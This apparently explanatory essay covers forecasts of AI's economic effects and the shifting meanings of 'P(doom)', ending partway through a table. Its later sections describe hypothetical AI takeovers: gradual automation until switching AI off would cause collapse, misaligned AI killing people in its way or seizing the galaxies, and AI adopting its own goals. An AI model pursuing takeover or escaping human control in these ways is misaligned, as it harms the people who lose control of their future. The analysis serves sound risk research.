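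The groups gave similar odds of substantial progress. Economists put 14% on the rapid scenario, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The growth forecasts are five-year averages, and the table gives each group's median. For 2025 to 2029, the medians in the rapid scenario were closer together, ranging from 3.3% for economists to 3.7% for AI experts and superforecasters. Recent American growth has been about 2.4%.

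These are modest numbers for a world with automated scientists and chief executives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, notes that the last time American growth exceeded 3.5% over a ten-year period was in 1992–2001. The higher rate would still make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. In their written explanations, economists cited decades of delay between past inventions and their effects on productivity, shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population. They also expected workers to use AI sparingly. Even in the rapid scenario, their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

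About 62% of American adults have a job or are looking for one. Economists expected this share to fall to 55.0% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow. The researchers treat the difference of 4.2 percentage points as the effect of AI. In a population of 270 million adults, that is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million.

The modest growth forecasts may partly reflect how the researchers set up the questions. The first growth period ends at the beginning of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of that year. If a forecaster expected the rapid scenario's AI to appear in the summer of 2030 and transform the economy by December, none of that growth would count toward their first forecast. The forecast for the late 2040s doesn't have this problem. The survey also showed respondents a prominent chart of past growth, which Karger and colleagues concede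 may have pulled answers toward the historical rate.

### Separating the odds of rapid AI from its effects

A median doesn't show why forecasters above and below it disagree. To find out, Karger and colleagues split up the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

For some questions, respondents gave a low, middle and high figure, overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each set of figures. They used these distributions and each respondent's probability of rapid AI to work out what that person's answers implied for the other two scenarios, which they treated as one. They then pooled everyone's distributions. In effect, they drew a scenario at random, then a forecaster, giving more weight to those who thought that scenario likely, and then a growth rate from that forecaster's distribution.

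Let Y be growth, R the scenario and I the forecaster. E stands for an average and V for a variance, and the upright bar again means "given". The total variance has four parts:

V[Y] = E[V[Y | R, I]] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y | R] | I])

In order, they measure:

1. how unsure each forecaster is about growth within a scenario
2. how much forecasters disagree about growth within a scenario
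3. how unsure each forecaster is about which scenario will happen
4. how much forecasters disagree about the odds of the scenarios

The paper illustrates this with two invented forecasters, A and B. The standard deviation measures how unsure each one is.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI | Growth if AI is rapid | Growth otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 8.0%, standard deviation 0.9 | 2.0%, standard deviation 0.6 |
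| B | 10% | 6.0%, standard deviation 0.9 | 2.4%, standard deviation 0.6 |

Their average chance of rapid AI is 25%. A gives it four times the probability that B does, so A has four-fifths of the weight in the rapid scenario, and average growth there is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. In the other scenario A has two-fifths of the weight, and the average is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%. The gap between the two averages is 5.36 points. The four parts are then:

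1. 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² ≈ 0.47
2. 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.19
3. the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9, times 5.36² ≈ 4.74
4. the variance of 40% and 10%, which is 0.15², times 5.36² ≈ 0.65

The total is about 6.05. A and B disagree mainly about the odds of rapid AI, so the fourth part is more than three times the second.

Two more invented forecasters, C and D, both give rapid AI a 25% chance. If it happens, C expects 3.5% growth and D expects 12%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise and are as unsure within each scenario as A and B. The fourth part is zero because they agree on the odds. The second part is 0.25 × 4.25², or about 4.5, which is 40% of the total. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 4.5% growth, a wider gap than the one between A and B, even though C and D have the same timelines.

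The last two columns below give the study's results for real forecasters: 2030 growth according to the economists and AI experts together, and 2050 labour force participation according to the AI experts alone.

| Share of total variance | A and B | C and D | All experts: growth, 2030 | AI experts: participation, 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 8% | 4% | 79.1% | 34.0% |
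| Disagreement within a scenario | 3% | 40% | 15.5% | 61.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 55% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement about the odds | 11% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Disagreement between experts accounts for only about 16% of the variance in forecasts of growth in 2030. The other 84% or so is each expert's own uncertainty, as a typical expert thinks quite a wide range of growth rates is possible. Nearly all of the disagreement arises within the scenarios, which accounts for 15.5% of the total variance, while different odds account for 0.4%. In this respect the experts resemble C and D. The AI experts' forecasts of participation in 2050 are unusual because disagreement outweighs uncertainty, but almost none of that disagreement comes from different odds either.

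Simpler comparisons support the finding. Economists who gave the rapid scenario above-median odds expected 2.6% growth in 2030, and the rest expected 2.2%. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the first group expected slightly less growth than the second, 3.3% compared with 3.5%. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid AI progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study, but made the same overall forecast of 2.5% growth in 2030. For the late 2040s, the panel's economists forecast growth half a percentage point higher than the main study did.

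Forecasters who expected faster growth if AI progress was rapid also tended to expect fewer adults in the labour force. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% in 2030 in that scenario expected 46.6% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, against 58% for the other economists. Among superforecasters, the medians were 30% for the high-growth group, which had only ten people, and 59% for the rest. Two superforecasters could therefore assign the same probability to rapid AI progress but expect very different shares of adults to be in the labour force if it happened.

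### What three scenarios can hide

Some of the disagreement that the study attributes to economics may be about AI capabilities. "Rapid" has no upper limit, so one forecaster may imagine systems that barely meet the description while another imagines superintelligence. If they then forecast different growth, the method counts the difference as disagreement about AI's economic effects.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little. When respondents' written reasons departed from the scenario descriptions, they mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. That is some reassurance that respondents pictured similar AI in 2030. It is less reassuring about 2050, because the scenarios stop at the end of 2030 and respondents had to guess what AI would do over the next twenty years. One person might expect it to stall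 and another might expect it to keep improving. The most striking figure, the 61.7% for AI experts, comes from a 2050 question.

Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario causes a similar problem. Economists disagreed widely about how likely slow progress was, and the middle half of their probabilities ran from 17% to 60%. Any effect this had on their growth forecasts counts as disagreement *within* a scenario. The combined scenario accounts for about 70% of the within-scenario disagreement about growth in 2030, and for more than 80% of the AI experts' within-scenario disagreement about participation in 2050. Some of this disagreement probably concerns ageing, immigration or trade, and has little to do with AI. If we count only disagreement within the rapid scenario, the conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin, with 4.6% against 0.4% for growth and 10.2% against 0.7% for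 participation.

The method also limits how large the last row of the table can be. Disagreement about the odds adds to the variance only to the extent that the scenarios lead to different growth, and the pooled experts expected only about one extra percentage point of growth in the rapid scenario. The two "which scenario" rows together make up about 5% of the variance, so disagreement about the odds could not have exceeded that, however far apart the experts were. The last row's share is tiny partly because the experts shared a belief that even rapid AI would not change growth very much by 2030.

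Cunningham may since have given a reason to be wary of that belief. In his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), he writes that after two years of working on the economics of AI he had never really asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can. Once he did, he thought it might happen and that "things would go bananas". Some respondents may have forecast 3.5% growth without picturing the rapid scenario that literally, while others may have pictured it clearly and still expected power stations to take years to build. We can't tell from the survey which respondents did which, but we might find out by talking to them.

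### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both came out in April 2025, and people often treat them as opposites. In July, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop trying to find a strong disagreement about the near future, and were surprised when they couldn't.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) lists eleven points both sides agree on. Kapoor and Narayanan's co-writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* side. The paper defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do nearly everything people do faster and more cheaply. Until such AI exists, both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology. They expect people to move to another part of their job when AI automates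 one part, and industries to hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that "things would not be normal at all" if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. New jobs would no longer protect workers, because the AI would be better than people at learning those too.

Both sides thought AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely". They also thought AI would not be independently discovering new science by then. That last prediction looks wrong if mathematics counts, since AI was solving open problems in the field by 2026.

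Both sides also want outside audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, according to Asterisk, which published the statement. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI act in line with human values, and that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Both think it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid advances in secret.

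Kokotajlo and his colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how AI would become strong AGI. Kokotajlo's group expects progress to speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they call this their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, and expect AI to start improving itself in this way within two to ten years. They think we can infer little about the AI that this process would produce from a list of things today's AI can't do.

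Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory can build strong AGI on its own, because AI would have to learn from long use in the real world. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so better technical design can't remove them. An AI might write excellent software for a hospital, but the hospital would still have to change how it works before benefiting from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

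The disagreement is about timelines as well as effects. Because Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI requires slow contact with the world, they doubt that it will arrive soon, and an early arrival would count against their view of how AI develops. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI manages to improve itself. If progress speeds up sharply after AI takes over AI research, Kokotajlo and his colleagues are probably right, but if research keeps running into shortages of real-world data and experience, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case.

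A later date doesn't always mean milder effects, either. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project published a proposal in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and making AI companies more open. In the accompanying scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and spend a cautious decade preparing. According to Rodriguez and Cox, even this slowdown involves "economic growth roughly doubling every year". This could mean that the economy doubles each year or that its growth rate does. On the second reading, growth that starts at 3% reaches 24% after three years, nearly seven times the rate the median economist expected for the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid.

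## Which outcomes count as doom?

Suppose a forecaster called Ines has divided 100 points among six possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI. To get a P(doom), she still has to decide how far down the list to count outcomes as doom.

| Outcome | Points | P(doom) if doom means this row and those above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans go extinct | 5 | 5% |
| Civilisation collapses for good, with some survivors | 3 | 8% |
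| AI permanently controls people's future, and they live badly | 7 | 15% |
| AI permanently controls people's future, and they live comfortably | 20 | 35% |
| People keep control but lose much of what they could have achieved | 10 | 45% |
| A good future | 55 | |

Ines can honestly give any of the five figures in the last column. The biggest step, from 15% to 35%, depends on whether she counts it as doom if people live well but no longer control their future.

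The order of the rows is also debatable, since some people think permanent misery would be worse than extinction. If Ines agrees, and uses "doom" only for the worst outcome, she might say 7%.

### Extinction, collapse, takeover and disempowerment

Extinction is the easiest of these outcomes to define, but defining it still involves some choices. The Oxford philosopher Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only an early end would be a catastrophe. She also doesn't want to count cases where humans evolve into a new species, or leave Earth and thrive on other planets. Her best definition based on extinction is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", where "sentient" means able to feel. AI could kill every human without meeting that definition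 if AI systems that think and feel survived. Forecasters who talk about extinction usually mean simply that no humans are left.

The most important question about a collapse is whether the survivors recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, but humanity could still recover, and existential if humanity could never regain its full potential. Greaves' example of a permanent collapse is a nuclear war or pandemic that reduces the survivors to subsistence, after which advanced civilisation never returns. A disaster that killed a billion people could therefore belong in Ines's "good future" row if the survivors rebuilt, though most people would find that odd.

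In an AI takeover, AI systems end up making the decisions that matter. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, count it as a takeover even when people hand over those decisions voluntarily. A company that waits for human approval may lose business to one that doesn't, so managers could give up one decision after another. In the paper's model, a takeover can also go extremely well. People enjoy abundance if the AI's goals match human interests and the AI can correct those goals as it learns more. Explosive growth in the model requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back.

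Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, uses "AI takeover" more narrowly. He means that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them. A 50% chance of takeover would be much worse under Christiano's definition than under Growiec and Prettner's.

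Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Like extinction, it is one possible result of a takeover. The term applies whether people's living conditions are terrible or comfortable. A permanent dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power is harder to classify, since a few humans keep control while everyone else loses it.

### Existential catastrophe

The broadest common definition comes from philosophy. In 2013 Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" too early or to drastically and permanently ruin its potential to develop in desirable ways. In 2020 Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential"; an existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. Greaves considers the two definitions essentially equivalent, because extinction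 also destroys potential.

"Potential" is harder to define. It could mean the value of the best future still possible. Greaves objects with the case of a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, though people have a 1% chance of overthrowing it. On this reading, humanity has lost no potential, because the best future is still possible. Yet she thinks the dictatorship should count as an existential catastrophe.

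She prefers to use expected value, the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already suggested a definition of this kind. In simplified form, Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if

V(now) − V(if the event happens) > α × [V(now) − V(if humanity goes extinct at once)]

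where V is the expected value of the future and α is some large fraction below 1. Suppose V is 100 now and 0 if humanity goes extinct at once, and α is 0.9. If the dictatorship lasts, the future is worth 2, and if people overthrow it, the future is worth 100 again. The expected value under the dictatorship is then 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98. The loss is about 97, which is more than 90, so the dictatorship counts.

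People applying the same test can disagree about whether comfortable disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Someone who values such a future at 60 sees a loss of 40 and doesn't count it as one. Someone who thinks life is hardly worth having without control over one's future might value it at 5, a loss of 95, and count it as one. They can therefore put different probabilities on "existential catastrophe" even if they agree about everything that will happen.

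### Hard cases

| Case | Human extinction? | Takeover in Christiano's sense? | Existential catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills nearly everyone but keeps a few thousand people alive | No | Yes | Yes, unless the AI goes on to create something of great value |
| People keep the solar system and AI takes the galaxies | No | Yes, unless the AI cares a lot about helping people | Depends on what the galaxies are worth and what the AI does with them |
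| People gradually lose their influence and nobody notices | No | Yes, if the AI doesn't share their values | Yes, if the loss is permanent and large |
| AI successors that people would endorse replace humanity | Yes | No | No |

A forecaster who defines doom as extinction has to say that humanity escapes doom in the first case, even though almost everyone dies. Christiano avoids this problem by forecasting whether *most* humans, meaning more than half, will die. Timing complicates the extinction definition further if the AI leaves too few people to sustain a population. The survivors might live out their natural lives, and humanity would then go extinct decades after the takeover.

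The second case has caused the most argument. Spacecraft from Earth could in principle reach about four billion galaxies, and some people think humanity's potential includes settling them. If AI takes all of them and leaves people the solar system, humanity loses nearly everything it might have had, but nobody alive has to be worse off, and some people call this a good outcome.

Bostrom's wording also leaves room for those who like this outcome to be right, because AI systems built by humans are themselves Earth-originating intelligent life. If these systems fill the galaxies with flourishing minds, they may be fulfilling the potential of that life. An AI that spared the solar system might share enough of our values to do so. If it turned the galaxies into paperclips instead, many of those who like the outcome would probably change their minds.

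Whether an outcome counts as doom can depend on how much of its potential humanity loses. A future in which people realised 1% of what was possible could still be better than anything in history, so one participant in an online debate about these terms counts only losses above about 99.999%. By that threshold, if value rises in proportion to the number of galaxies, people could avoid an existential catastrophe by keeping 40,000 of the four billion galaxies, but not by keeping only the solar system.

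Grey and Segerie illustrate a gradual loss of influence by retelling a story by the researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Companies automate one department at a time. Automated companies start to trade mostly with each other, because they answer in seconds and human suppliers take hours. Life gets better at first, with cheaper houses and food, so people have little reason to object. No one could say on which day the takeover happened. By the time people notice it, AI runs the electricity, water and food supply, and switching it off would cause immediate collapse.

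Greaves describes a related case in which advanced technology makes a dictatorship permanent, but people don't find out until years later. She wants the definition to count the moment the dictatorship became permanent, since finding out doesn't make the future any worse. If she is right, people could still be quoting a P(doom) of 20% years after doom had happened.

People generally treat extinction as the worst part of existential catastrophe, but if AI successors replaced us, every human could be gone without an existential catastrophe having occurred. Greaves thinks that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the AI is intelligent and sentient. Even replacement by AI that feels nothing might not be a catastrophe, if that AI created huge numbers of other beings with good lives. Ord similarly explains, in a passage quoted in *Are existential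 risks just about humanity*, that the focus on "humanity" in his own definition isn't meant to exclude the value of, for example, other animals. A person who expects worthy successors could therefore put extinction at 30% and existential catastrophe at 10%.

### Values and predictions

Some of these disputes are about facts, such as whether an AI would spare the solar system. Studying how AI systems acquire their goals could inform that prediction. But that research couldn't settle whether a comfortable life without control counts as doom, so someone who agrees with every number in Ines's table could still arrive at a different P(doom).

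Moral theories differ even on how bad extinction is. If the value of the future is the total wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, early extinction is enormously bad, because it prevents so many lives. Greaves explains that it is less clear how bad extinction is on "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness may not think extinction is bad at all. Others think it would be good, because of what humans do to animals. Some of these people would still want a word for a permanent dictatorship, which they can condemn without deciding how bad extinction is.

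How much someone cares about the distant future also affects which outcomes they count as doom. Suppose a person discounts future benefits by 1% a year. A benefit in a thousand years is then worth about one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today, and galaxies that take millions of years to reach are worth practically nothing. This person wouldn't consider losing those galaxies a catastrophe, but someone who doesn't discount at all might think it nearly as bad as extinction.

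The definition matters less to people who think the outcomes in the middle are unlikely. Some expect AI to kill people once they are powerless and in the way. If Ines agreed, she would move most of her 27 points from disempowerment to extinction, and her five figures would be much closer together. Two people who can't agree on what to call doom may therefore have a factual question to discuss first, which is how likely people would be to survive a takeover.

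### Paul Christiano's figures

Christiano thinks people could well survive an AI takeover. He published separate estimates for several outcomes in April 2023, after listeners misread some numbers he gave on a podcast. By "powerful AI" he meant AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
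| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths for other reasons, 15% in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia |

The three outcomes overlap, so nobody should add them up. Subtracting is more useful. Most humans die in 11 of the 22 points that he gives to takeover, so he thinks a takeover is as likely as not to leave most people alive. Most people also survive in 26 of the 46 points in the last row. (This is approximate. He admitted to treating the death of most humans from other causes as if it were the same as extinction.)

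Christiano's main reason for expecting survivors is that AI systems might care about humans a little. But he wrote that the chance of everyone literally dying makes little difference to his own priorities, because a world run by AI that cares so little about people seems bad for them anyway. So he seems to care more about the first row, while someone who mainly wants to stay alive would look at the second.

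Later summaries omitted his careful breakdown. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reports on a podcast in which Christiano put the chance of a takeover that ends with many or most humans dead at 10–20%. He also said that overall there might be "a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. The headline gives only the 50% figure.

Grey and Segerie print a diagram of Christiano's whole view, but their list of P(doom)s gives only "46%" for him. Neighbouring entries include 50% for Holden Karnofsky and 20% for Yoshua Bengio. Grey and Segerie warn that some people on the list mean extinction and others mean permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe, but a reader can't tell which meaning applies to which entry.

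Growiec and Prettner put Christiano at "about 50%". They took their figures from the *List of p(doom) values* kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development. The list has one entry per person. PauseAI explains that P(doom) most often refers to AI taking over, which Christiano puts at 22%. Growiec and Prettner explain in a footnote that it typically means human extinction this century. Christiano's closest figure for that is 20%, for most people dying within ten years of powerful AI. Readers who rely on either explanation will think he was more than twice as pessimistic as he was. Later in the paper, Growiec and Prettner define doom as extinction *or* permanent disempowerment, which still leaves out most of the 15 percentage points he gives to other ways of ruining the future.

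They make a similar mistake with Ord, saying he puts human extinction by 2100 at about one in six. Ord's estimate, in his book *The Precipice*, was for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, a category that also includes permanent collapse and dystopia.

### A low P(doom) and a high chance of existential catastrophe

Christiano puts the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at a little over twice the chance that most people die. Vladimir Nesov, a regular participant in online debates about AI risk, thinks the gap can be far larger. He argues that a P(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

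Someone might assign a 20% probability to extinction and other horrors, and use "doom" only for these. They might assign another 75% to futures in which AI takes almost the entire reachable universe and leaves people safe in one corner of it, and the last 5% to futures in which humanity keeps its potential. This person can say "20%" and sound fairly hopeful, while putting existential catastrophe, which covers the first two groups, at 95%.

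Nesov takes the middle outcome seriously because keeping people alive in the solar system would use almost none of a superintelligence's resources, so it might do this even if it cared about them only slightly. Letting them have a large share of the galaxies would mean giving up a great deal more.

If a speaker counts extinction as doom, and counts every kind of doom as an existential catastrophe, then

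P(extinction) ≤ P(doom) ≤ P(existential catastrophe)

A person who puts extinction at 90% must have a P(doom) between 90% and 100%, and one who puts existential catastrophe at 5% can't have a P(doom) above 5%, so in both cases it hardly matters what "doom" means. But a person who puts extinction at 10% and existential catastrophe at 95% could have a P(doom) anywhere from 10% to 95%, depending on the definition, so Nesov wants people to say what they expect about permanent disempowerment.

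Nesov suspects that some people benefit from the confusion. A low P(doom) is easier to defend than a low chance of existential catastrophe, and listeners may mistake the first for the second. The reverse can also happen, when someone announces a very high P(doom) but puts extinction at only about 50%. Nesov's example of an unclear claim comes from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put existential risk at 0–10%. That would be an unusual view if Mann meant existential risk in Bostrom's sense, and a fairly common one if he meant extinction.

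In a dialogue from the same debates, Alice and Bob both think that AI will probably take control and probably won't kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and says her P(doom) is 90%. Bob doesn't count it, so he asks why AI would kill everyone. He says that his own P(doom) is about 5% and that building AI is worth the risk. Bob thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and is willing to accept it to get the technology, but Alice concludes that he puts it at 5%.

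This is a false disagreement, since their forecasts are nearly the same. They do disagree about whether AI is worth losing control of the future, but they never discuss that because they are arguing about whether AI will kill people.

Nesov's arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that someone *could* hold such a view, and there is a little evidence that some people do. The organiser of an informal poll among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, gave a 15% chance of mass deaths if AGI is built and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass deaths. The organiser counts even gentle AI control as doom, so their total is 75%. Someone with the same expectations who counted only mass deaths would say 15%.

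### Objections to counting lost potential

That poll also supports Nesov's critics. Respondents chose the mildest scenario they would still call doom, from a list that ran from a catastrophe of suffering to a rich world with more inequality. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not consider disempowerment to be doom. The sample is tiny, but one would expect these people to know Bostrom's definition and sympathise with it.

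The critics argue that most people judge a future by comparing it with the present. A violent death takes away something people already have, while missing out on billions of galaxies is a failure to improve, so it seems absurd to call both "doom". It would be strange to call a flourishing humanity doomed because it decided that other galaxies would take too many resources to settle. Nesov replies that humanity is the only known intelligent species in a position to claim those galaxies and has no good reason to give them up to AI.

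Another objection is that an AI that seizes the universe but respects our boundaries is too unlikely to worry about. As Nesov points out, this is a forecast, and people shouldn't build their forecasts into their definitions. If each speaker excludes from "doom" whatever they consider improbable, people with different forecasts will mean different things by the word, and they are the ones who most need to understand each other. Christiano's figures also suggest that some informed people don't consider survival after a takeover so improbable.

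Critics also object to the word "existential". When a politician calls a war existential for a country, people understand that the country might cease to exist. They would feel misled if the politician only meant that it might grow more slowly. Critics say that most people now use "existential risk" in this ordinary sense rather than Bostrom's, much as they no longer use "meme" the way Richard Dawkins did. Defenders answer that people who care about the whole future still need a name for losing most of it. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint, but thinks that a badly named concept still needs a definition. She also suggests that the term can be taken literally, because the existence of a flourishing future is at risk.

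### Should "existential risk" mean extinction?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose using "existential risk" primarily to mean the risk of human extinction. They acknowledge that philosophers such as Ord use the term more broadly, but argue that the current debate about AI is mostly about extinction. They also found that people on both sides use such terms loosely. Aidan Gomez, who criticizes the focus on existential risk, uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and Bengio, who thinks the risk is serious, does the same with "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat".

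The proposal would remove much of the argument about values. Whether any humans are left is a question of fact, and people can answer it without agreeing on how good a comfortable life under AI would be. Greaves notes that, of the existing definitions, only those based on extinction avoid value judgements altogether. They might therefore suit scientific discussions, where people often discourage such judgements.

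The debate may not be mostly about extinction. Grey and Segerie include permanent disempowerment in existential risk, Growiec and Prettner include it in doom, and PauseAI reports that doom most often means takeover. Counting only extinction also has the repugnant consequence that AI could keep people alive in misery forever without causing an existential catastrophe. Greaves rejects definitions based only on extinction because people who study these risks worry at least as much about other, similarly bad outcomes.

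The new meaning would also change how readers interpret older figures. Ines's chance of existential catastrophe would fall from 45% to 5%, though she expects the same future. The outcomes covered by the other 40 percentage points would need their own names. Half of those points are for comfortable disempowerment, the outcome people find hardest to classify.

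## Doom from what cause, by when, and on what assumptions?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that "AI could kill all humans" and that he thought this more than 10% likely "within the next decade". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) wondered why the post drew such a strong reaction, since other insiders had said similar things.

Hubinger named an outcome and a time horizon but not a cause, and he didn't say whether he was assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they are. Two people could accept his 10% and still disagree about the cause and that assumption.

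### Four causes

A misaligned AI might kill people who are in its way. Someone might use an obedient AI to kill people, for example by having it design a virus. AI might contribute to a war or a collapse that people would otherwise have avoided. Or people might gradually lose their jobs, their votes and finally their food supply to machines that nobody built to harm them.

Press accounts often simplify this list. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) has two paths, people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) lists five, based on whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or the AI itself.

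They tell a story for each. In one, rival countries program "red lines" into their drone fleets, and leaders tighten these limits to look tough. One violation triggers an automatic attack, which crosses another red line, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead. In another, a robotics company caught up in a war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. In the story where nobody sets out to kill humanity, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and the electorate. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food, and most of the remaining people starve.

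Each cause of doom needs its own precautions. The drones in the first of these stories do what their owners programmed them to do, so better alignment research would not have saved anyone.

| Cause | Precautions aimed at it |
| --- | --- |
| Misaligned AI | Alignment research, tests for hidden goals, reliable ways to switch a system off |
| Deliberate misuse | Limits on who can use the strongest models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, vaccine stockpiles |
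| War or collapse | Arms-control treaties, human approval for attacks, backups for power and water |
| Gradual displacement | Laws that keep people in charge of companies and governments and give them a share of what machines earn |

Suppose Priya and Tom both think there is a 12% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. Priya attributes 10 percentage points to misaligned AI, 1 to misuse and 1 to war. Tom attributes 1 to misaligned AI, 8 to misuse, 2 to war and 1 to gradual displacement. A breakthrough that halved the risk from misaligned AI would lower Priya's total to 7% but Tom's only to 11.5%. Rules that halved the risk from misuse would lower Tom's total to 8% but Priya's only to 11.5%. If a government could pursue only one of these, Priya would recommend working on the breakthrough and Tom would recommend the rules.

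A precaution against one cause can also make another worse. If one country took control of all the leading AI models to keep them from terrorists, Tom might be relieved, but someone who mainly feared war would expect rival countries to consider attacking first. Critch and Tsimerman decline to recommend solutions, partly because someone must hold any power to prevent mass killing, and choosing who holds it is a political question.

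People often have several causes in mind. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton thinks an AI could come to want humans gone, though nobody intended it, because it may adopt its own intermediate goals. In a BBC interview the same month, he mentioned cyberattacks and deadly viruses developed by AI. A terrorist or a misaligned AI could be behind either, so we can't infer the cause from the weapon.

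Forecasters also disagree about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of an AI-related one. Forecasters who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming involved in so much that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the risks that don't involve AI were substantial on their own. A nuclear war in which both armies used AI for planning might count as an AI catastrophe for one group and not for the other, even if both groups thought the war equally likely.

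### Three scenarios near 20%

Even for a single cause, the same P(doom) can leave very different hopes for the other 80%. Growiec and Prettner consider only AI takeovers, and they leave out misuse and accidents, which they say would make the total risk higher. They break the risk into four probabilities:

- p₁, that transformative AI arrives within the chosen period, meaning AI better than people at every economically valuable task
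- p₂, that such AI takes over, if it arrives
- p₃, that its goals are misaligned, if it takes over
- p₄, that it starts out aligned but can't correct its goals later, when circumstances change or it learns that it was wrong

Doom can happen straight away through misalignment, or later through uncorrected goals, so

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner then make up values for the four probabilities that produce the P(doom)s of well-known people. Three of their scenarios come out between 15% and 20%. In "Radically Agnostic", all four probabilities are 50%. In "Machines of Loving Grace", transformative AI is certain but a takeover is only 30% likely. In "Grok Will Know Better", a takeover is 80% likely, but the AI will probably be well aligned and stay that way. They list these scenarios next to the P(doom)s of Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, but warn that nobody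 should attribute the four probabilities to these people.

The rest of each scenario follows by multiplication.

| Outcome | Economic growth | Radically Agnostic | Machines of Loving Grace | Grok Will Know Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
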